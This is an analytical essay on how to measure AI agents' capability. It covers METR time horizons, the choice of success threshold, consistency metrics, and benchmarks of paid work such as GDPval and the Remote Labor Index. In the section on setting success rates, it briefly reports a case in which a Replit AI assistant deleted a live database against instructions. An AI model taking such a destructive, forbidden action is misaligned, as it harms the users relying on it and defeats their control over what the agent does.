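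Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the flexible curve was just following noise by repeatedly fitting it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, but the re-analysis changes how the earlier growth should be interpreted. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

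They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore rank systems well even where its minutes are misleading. The longest tasks in the suite they studied take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight beyond that. It could flatten again between a week and a month, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

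Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is improving exponentially need such a unit. The objection matters a lot for forecasts but less for levels, which only have to be in the right order. A week-level system has to be more capable than a day-level one, but not by any specified amount. The flat stretch is a more serious problem for a level scale, since a "2-minute" level and a "20-minute" level would barely differ in difficulty.

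The human times also contain errors. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up, so tasks look shorter than they are. The hired workers' unfamiliarity with the projects makes tasks look longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of four hours could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

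An error that halves the estimated length of every task also halves every model's horizon, but it doesn't change the growth rate. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizon, but placing a model at a level depends on the horizon.

It is also unclear whether length itself makes long tasks hard. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. If its horizon were four hours, its success rate would then halve with every four hours of task length, to 25% at eight hours and 6% at sixteen. The curve in the worked example falls more slowly, to 35% and 23%. Some analysts have taken slow declines like this to mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

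Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this doesn't follow. Suppose the chance of failure per minute is constant within each task but higher for some tasks than for others. Most of the long tasks an agent completes will then be ones where that chance is low, and the overall curve will fall slowly even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. For any curve with b below about 0.69, including the one in the example, the chance of failure per minute within a task could be rising, falling or constant.

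Repeated runs on the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. For five leading models in the original suite, the results are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task, if several assumptions hold. In Time Horizon 1.1, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. A proper test would need versions of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. So a week-long horizon is good evidence that an agent can solve problems that take people a week, but weak evidence that it can work reliably through a week's worth of steps.

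### Horizons outside software

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a ten-hour horizon in one kind of work might have a horizon of a few minutes in another.

The method works badly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans had little relation to AI success in video understanding, where METR questioned whether the metric was sound. They also cite a later study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad set of labour-market tasks. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and the point where it crosses 50% has little meaning.

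Progress is probably uneven as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. Both suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results, because a program can check the answers. METR's main tasks can also be checked automatically, so their horizons may well grow faster than horizons for work that is hard to check. This fits METR's own experiments, in which agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that horizon estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal research work.

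### Day-level and week-level as rungs

Durations are useful as levels on a scale because they are easy to understand, have a natural order and have no upper limit. They would also make some vague definitions testable. For example, the third stage of OpenAI's scale, an agent that can spend several days acting for a user, could be defined as a time horizon of 24 working hours on a named set of tasks. This would still measure only how hard the tasks are, so an assessor would have to check separately how much the agent left to its user.

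METR measures task length in hours of human work, so a "day" is about 8 hours and a "week" about 40. Readers who picture an agent running around the clock may assume 24 and 168 hours instead.

A horizon also requires much less than Ngo's definition. On most cognitive tasks, a 1-week AGI would do better work than most experts could do in a week. A 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks requires only a 50% success rate, mostly in software and related fields. The poor results on judgment tasks suggest the difference is large in practice. A claim like "week-level in software" is reasonable, but "week-level AI" would require measurements in other fields and a rule for combining them.

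Even within software, the measurements are often too imprecise to distinguish one level from the next. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than one working week. A cautious assessor would award a level only when the lower end of the interval reaches it, so Opus 4.6 would be hour-level despite a central estimate of 12 hours. The human times could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a total range of more than five to one, and a working week is only five times as long as a working day.

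More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If four experts each attempted 50 week-long tasks, they would need 8,000 hours in total, about four years of full-time work for one person, and some attempts would fail. Estimating the lengths takes much less work, and METR did that for most of its long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. Anyone who uses such estimates to place a system at the week level should report how many of the tasks a person has completed.

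## Choosing the success rate that counts as being able to do a task

An agent with a week-long time horizon at a 50% success rate fails about half of the tasks that take a person a week. Whether it "can do" week-long tasks depends on the success rate required. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could do the work at all might accept one success in ten, while a company that sends the results straight to its customers might reject an agent that fails one time in fifty. If neither states a rate, they can disagree about whether the agent can do the work even when they see the same test results.

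### One horizon at several success rates

The agent in the earlier worked example had a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope, b, of 0.6. METR's logistic curve can be rearranged to give the task length t at which the agent reaches any chosen success rate P:

t = h × 2^(−ln(P/(1 − P))/b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and ln is the natural logarithm. METR (2026) gives an equivalent formula in a note on its modelling assumptions. For a success rate of 80%, P/(1 − P) is 4, its logarithm is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is a fifth of four hours, or 48 minutes. For 99%, P/(1 − P) is 99, its logarithm is 4.60, and dividing by 0.6 gives 7.66. Since 2^7.66 is about 202, the 99% horizon is 240 minutes divided by 202, or about 1.2 minutes.

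The simpler assumption of a constant chance of failure per minute of human work gives different answers. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it as a model of AI agents, in which the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps and that failing any one of them ends the attempt, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The task length t at which the success rate is P is then t = h × log₂(1/P), where h is the length at which the success rate is 50%. With h at 240 minutes, t is 77 minutes for an 80% success rate (240 × 0.322) and 3.5 minutes for 99% (240 × 0.0145).

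| Required success rate | Logistic curve, b = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 hours | 9 hours 17 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 98% | 2.7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 1.2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 21 seconds |

Suppose a scale has levels at one second, one minute, one hour and one eight-hour working day. On the logistic curve, this agent reaches the one-day level if the required success rate is 20%, the one-hour level at 50%, the one-minute level at 80% and only the one-second level at 99.9%. A developer who can choose the required success rate after seeing the results can therefore choose the agent's level.

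The chosen success rate also affects when a system reaches a level. Ord calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives a delay of just under two years.

### How far to trust the conversion

Published 50% and 80% horizons differ by roughly the amount in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. METR's original figures for GPT-5, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Ord's model predicts a ratio of about three.

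That may not count against Ord's model, because METR gets both numbers from the same logistic curve. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit an agent's high and low success rates separately. METR (2026) points out in another note, on the limitations of time horizons, that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on tasks near its 20% horizon.

Careless failures on very short tasks can also distort the logistic curve. It predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons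 by up to 100%. Doubling GPT-5's 80% horizon would bring its ratio down to about Ord's figure.

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. In the notation above, that curve is P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), and Ord's original model is the special case where k is 1. The fitted values of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. At that value, with the same four-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 36 minutes and the 99% horizon is 12 seconds.

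Ord took the low k to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Zhao proved that a slowly falling curve can't establish this. But converting a horizon from one success rate to another requires only a curve that fits success rates across tasks, regardless of how the risk of failure changes within each task. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but in an example Ord gives, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. An assessor can therefore convert a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon with an error of perhaps a factor of two, but converting it to a 99% horizon gives little more than a guess.

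### Half of the tasks, or half of the time

An agent with a 50% success rate might always solve the same half of the tasks, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each one. An employer would probably prefer the first kind, because people could learn which tasks to give it. The second kind would be more useful to someone who can try each task repeatedly and recognise a correct result.

GPT-5 was between these extremes. Its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours split roughly into thirds, with mixed results in one third. The table below shows what five attempts per task would produce, assuming a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the tasks with mixed results.

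| Pattern of success | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Half always solved, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Thirds, as with GPT-5 | 50% | 66% | 34% |

Retrying would therefore help GPT-5 much less than its 50% success rate suggests. Five attempts raise the share of tasks with at least one success from 50% to 66%, and further attempts could add only about one percentage point. The limit might be a little higher in practice, since GPT-5 could still succeed on the fiftieth attempt at a task it failed in all of METR's runs. Even completing 66% of tasks this way depends on someone being able to pick out the successful attempt.

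The same ambiguity affects horizons at other rates. An 80% horizon could be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second is shorter, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length and pull the overall rate down. Zhao cites a re-analysis by Jonas Moss in which switching between the two definitions changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Someone delegating a mix of work needs the figure for randomly chosen tasks.

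### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. The benchmark simulates customer service. One language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow the company's rules, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail tasks, it had less than a 25% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight.

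Pass@k, an older measure with a confusingly similar name, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Suppose an agent passes six of eight runs on one task. There are 70 ways to choose four of those eight runs, and only 15 contain no failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Every set of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%, which could mislead a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time.

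Requiring repeated success can also shorten time horizons. Zhao reports a calculation by Merlet Echavarría (2026), based on METR's data, in which requiring four successes in four runs makes the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. A four-hour horizon would become about one hour 40 minutes. If Ord's original model held and all tasks of equal length were equally hard, the horizon would fall to one hour. If the AI solved each task either every time or never, the horizon would stay at four hours.

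The broadest recent test is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. They ran 15 models five times on each task. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

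The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and close to 0 if about half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. A combined score that also covered robustness and predictability improved only a little over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

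Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. But the consistency formula also gives the highest score to an agent that fails every time, so small models may score well partly because they fail consistently. A pass^k score avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

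A model can score well on identical runs and still do worse when conditions change slightly. The same study found that many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A success threshold should therefore apply across several wordings of a task, since users won't all use the test's wording.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

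METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. It says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The results would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. METR still expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

METR estimates in its note on limitations that measuring a 99% success rate would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. An agent whose true success rate is 50% has only a 3% chance of passing five independent tasks in a row, so five straight passes are good evidence of a higher rate. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is above 80% requires 14 straight passes. For 99%, it requires 299, and a single failure would mean testing more. The whole Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks,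 spread over lengths from about a second to 30 hours.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were unsolvable, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Existing benchmarks often have much higher error rates. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

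The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's measurements reach a ceiling only because the 50% pass mark is so low. An agent can reach the top of the test by solving half of the longest tasks, but we wouldn't say that an employee who failed half of their assignments was too capable to measure.

Marcus is right about the arithmetic. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could therefore move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The model's 80% horizon was under two hours on METR's curve, well within the range of the tasks. Raising the threshold is also cheaper than adding longer tasks. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

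But a higher threshold would only postpone the problem. On the example curve, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so at the 3.6-month doubling time, it would take about eight months to reach the current 50% horizon. At 99%, the test would run out of error-free short tasks instead of long ones. The 50% ceiling also reflects real progress, since earlier models failed nearly all of the tasks that Opus 4.6 solved half the time. I think the objection is strongest against people who treat a 50% horizon as the length of work they can safely hand over. METR warns against this and says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

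### Setting the rate

The right threshold for delegating work depends mostly on what a failure costs and whether anyone will catch it. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and costs $400. An agent can attempt it for $10, and checking the result takes a person half an hour and costs $50. If the result fails the check, a person does the task from scratch. Using the agent costs $60 per attempt plus $400 for each failure, so it saves money whenever its success rate is above 60/400, or 15%.

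If instead nobody can check the result, and a mistake eventually costs $20,000, the required success rate is much higher. Using the agent saves $390 per task, so it is worthwhile only if the agent fails less than 390/20,000 of the time. That means a success rate above 98%, up from 15% for the same agent and the same four hours of work.

This calculation assumes that the person never makes the same mistake. If people also fail 2% of the time without anyone noticing, the agent can fail about 4% of the time before it becomes the worse choice, and the required success rate drops to 96%. The 15% figure is probably too low in practice, because checks miss some failures and somebody may have to clean up a failed attempt before starting again. METR expects more capable agents to fail in more complex ways, so each failure may take more work to fix.

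Checking takes much less work if the agent can flag the tasks it has probably failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence had become more accurate on average. On GAIA, however, the models had not become noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is accurate on average, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which tasks to check.

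Some failures are easy to see but hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Checking the finished work can't prevent such failures, so either a person has to approve the action beforehand or the agent has to be extremely reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so one overall success rate can hide the failures that matter most. An assessor should set a separate, much stricter limit for catastrophic failures. In aviation, the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

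The required success rate should also rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant for someone who reviews everything it does, but Rabanser and colleagues judge that it could be unacceptable if it acts alone.

A level defined as matching human experts needs a different standard, because experts fail too. Ord estimated from a graph that people succeeded on about half of METR's original tasks that took an hour and a half, and on a little over 20% of those that took twelve hours. These figures understate people's ability, since METR says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Even so, requiring 99% success on day-long tasks for an expert-level rating would probably exclude the experts. METR also cites research suggesting that people get even trivial tasks wrong 0.5% to 1% of the time.

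*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post that measures AI against human success rates, argues that using the same success rate at every task length probably underestimates progress toward human-level performance. People succeed less often as tasks get longer, so an agent could match them on very long tasks while succeeding far less than 50% of the time. The post does not claim that current data on people are good enough to predict when that will happen. To test a claim of expert-level performance, the assessor should measure experts' success rate at each task length, under the same conditions as the agent's, and use that rate as the threshold. At lengths where experts mostly fail, an agent could meet this threshold and still be too unreliable to use.

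## Measuring the share of paid work a system can do

METR's time horizons are based mainly on software work. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, sets a standard for the whole economy by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a profit of about $100 billion as the test for AGI in their contract. Profit is easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much work a system can do.

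The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard, the employment test, in 2005. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people do for pay, and progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as more demanding than having a robot earn a university degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

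Nilsson's standard requires only acceptable work, while the charter's requires better work than people do. Neither is specific enough to test. To test either one, an assessor needs a list of work, a weight for each item, a definition of good enough, and the system's price, since nobody would pay $500 for a $100 task.

### Counting tasks, hours or pay

A hypothetical insurance claims office has ten tasks and pays $3,000 in wages for every 100 hours of work. An AI system passes six of the tasks, all clerical.

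| Task | Hours | Hourly pay | Wages | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clerical tasks, such as logging claims and sending standard letters | 30 (5 each) | $20 | $600 | Yes |
| Estimating repair costs | 10 | $30 | $300 | No |
| Interviewing claimants | 20 | $30 | $600 | No |
| Investigating suspected fraud | 20 | $35 | $700 | No |
| Negotiating settlements | 20 | $40 | $800 | No |

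The system can do 60% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 30% of the hours and 20% of the wages. The claim that it can do most of the work is therefore true only if work is measured by the number of tasks.

The count also depends on how finely the assessor divides the work. If the list had one entry for "administration" instead of six clerical tasks, the system would pass one task in five. The shares of hours and pay would stay the same, so they are harder to manipulate.

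Weighting tasks by pay seems closest to the charter's "economically valuable", but it leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. The weights also change once people start using the system. If the insurer automated all six clerical tasks and stopped paying people to do them, the tasks would disappear from the next year's wage bill. The system's share of paid work would then fall from 20% to zero, even though it was still doing the same tasks. An assessor who weights by pay therefore has to fix a base year.

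### GDPval

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, by taking the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, according to a language model that classified the entries in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations.

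Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, the finished work of a human expert, and often reference files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

To score a model, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the expert's without being told which is which. The published scores cover a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% wins or ties. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra that September.

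These figures count ties as successes, which the charter's "outperform" does not seem to allow. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) split one GPT-5.2 score of 71% into 50% wins and 21% ties, so the model outperformed the experts on only half the tasks. The score also counts every task equally. Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose the occupations, but each occupation contributes the same number of tasks, however much its workers earn in total.

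The paper also estimates how much time a model saves after counting the time spent checking its work. On the public tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the expert, but its win rate was 39%. If an expert reviews each attempt and redoes the 61% that don't win from scratch, the average task takes about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

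With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the same speed and review time, the total would fall to about 175 minutes, a speed-up of 2.3 times. If an expert reviewed everything, the speed-up would be at most about 3.6 times, even for a model that never lost. The charter's term "highly autonomous" would presumably rule out having an expert review everything.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a test called the *Remote Labor Index* from work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They collected 550 past projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240. Each has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

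Three people compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. The AI counts as completing the project if a majority judge that its version satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI completes.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from better scaffolds and larger budgets. Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% because the testers had scored only 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. By the formula for sampling error used earlier, the 95% interval for 15.8% of 240 projects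 is wide, about 11% to 20%, but all of it is far below "most".

Mazeika and colleagues also report results by dollar value, which can change the ranking. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

Another of their measures, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the total price of a set of projects falls if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. An AI completes the first for $20 and the second for $250, and fails the third. It has completed 67% of the projects, worth 30% of the money. But the buyer would use it only for the first, and would save $80 out of $1,000, or 8%.

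### Newer tests of professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark developed with more than 250 industry experts, covers 55 fields of non-physical work and uses programs to check the results. When it came out in June 2026, agents on average fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, fully passing 45.9% of the 122 public tasks. The mix of tasks does not match the distribution of employment or pay, with 14 tasks in the physical sciences and two in law.

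The same leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra 42.6% when only full passes count and 73.1% when partly correct work earns credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% for the model on Agents' Last Exam, which matches neither figure. The leaderboard and OpenAI may have used different tasks, scoring or settings.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests office workflows that run across several applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar. The agent has to work out how to operate each application while following the company's rules, and a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right place. The public set has 600 tasks, split equally among finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, according to *AssetForge* (2026). The best models scored below 10% in April 2026, and by September OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

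Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The relevant files are mixed in with irrelevant ones, as in a real office.

| Test | Work covered | What counts as a pass | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (220 public) | A professional rates the work as good as an expert's or better | GPT-5.5, 84.9% (April 2026) |
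| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Work as good as the professional's, which a reasonable client would accept | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks in 55 fields | A program finds the whole result correct | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% (November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 600 public tasks in six business functions | A program finds the right data in the right applications | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% (September 2026) |
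| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in three professions | An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts | Claude Opus 4.6, 30% (February 2026) |

### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test and 6% on another

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. One possible reason is that GDPval measures which piece of work is better, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work.

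Acceptance alone would usually be an easier standard, because a client may be satisfied with work that is worse than an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of professionals to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to the expert's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the expert's version, and in about 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's. If 61% of GPT-5's work lost and 29% of that was unusable, about 82% of its work was usable, more than twice its win rate of 39%.

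But the Remote Labor Index requires the work to be both acceptable and as good as the professional's. A comparison can also be more lenient than an acceptance test, because the better of two poor versions still wins. The difference in standards may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Task length does not explain much either. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average as the GDPval tasks, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects within the Remote Labor Index got longer. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. The Center therefore chose not to report a time horizon for this work.

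GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply all the information needed for each task, but GDPval's requests may give more guidance. They often explain where to find the data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index uses briefs from real commissions, which may leave more for the agent to decide.

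The most important difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the type of file involved. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which the model delivers as text, spreadsheets or slides. Many Remote Labor Index projects involve 3D models, videos, floor plans or audio. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen.

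The two scores therefore describe different kinds of work, and whether a system can do "most" digital work depends on how much of each kind there is. If all digital work resembled one test or the other, more than about 56% would have to resemble GDPval for GPT-5.5 to be able to do most of it, and nobody has measured that share.

### Work that the tests leave out

None of these tests includes physical work. American workers earn more than $10 trillion a year, so the 44 occupations in GDPval account for less than a third of all wages. Even a perfect score would not show that a system can do most paid work. A company could reasonably limit its claim to work done on a computer, but that claim would be narrower than the one in the charter. A system that can only do computer work would also fail Nilsson's test, which includes physical jobs such as roofer's helper.

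The tests also separate tasks from the jobs they belong to. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require working with the client or on a team. In the claims office, both tests would exclude interviewing and negotiating. That leaves eight tasks, and the same six passes make up 75% of the tasks, 50% of the hours and 37.5% of the pay, so the system scores higher on every measure even though it hasn't improved.

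Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI had automated whole professions. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Mazeika and colleagues reply in part that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. That argument is plausible for a system that can do all of that work, but much weaker for one that completes 16% of the projects, or 85% of tasks chosen for being self-contained.

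Lists of work also go out of date. Most of the freelance projects with a known date are from the five years before the test came out, and the market has changed since. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and setting larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5% of GDPval tasks require a forecast or analysis as of a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

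Agents' Last Exam is meant to get a new public set of tasks about every six months. This keeps the tested work current, and including some old tasks in each new set would let testers check that the new ones are equally hard.

### How far reviewers agree

When two professionals judged the same GDPval comparison, they agreed 71% of the time. The comparisons may not be fully blind, because some models have recognisable habits. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

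Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence that they would agree about borderline work, because almost all the AI work in that round failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Borderline cases will become more common as models improve, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

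Scores became less accurate when an AI judge replaced the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, and gave Opus 4.8 more than double its human score. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge could help compare two models, but it should not be used to decide whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

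### Whether the economy would be a better test

If AI could do most paid work at a lower price, employers would eventually use it, and hiring, wages and growth would change. Data on these changes are useful evidence because they cover physical work and whole jobs, include the cost of checking the AI's work, and are not something a developer can train a model to improve.

Patwardhan and colleagues object that evidence from adoption comes too late. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change how they worked and governments had to change the rules. A benchmark can measure what a model can do before many people use it.

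Market evidence is also hard to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out, but this does not mean that AI can do 7% of the work. Some clients may have used AI to do the work themselves, while lower prices may have led others to buy more. Freelancers who use AI could also finish a project in fewer hours without being replaced.

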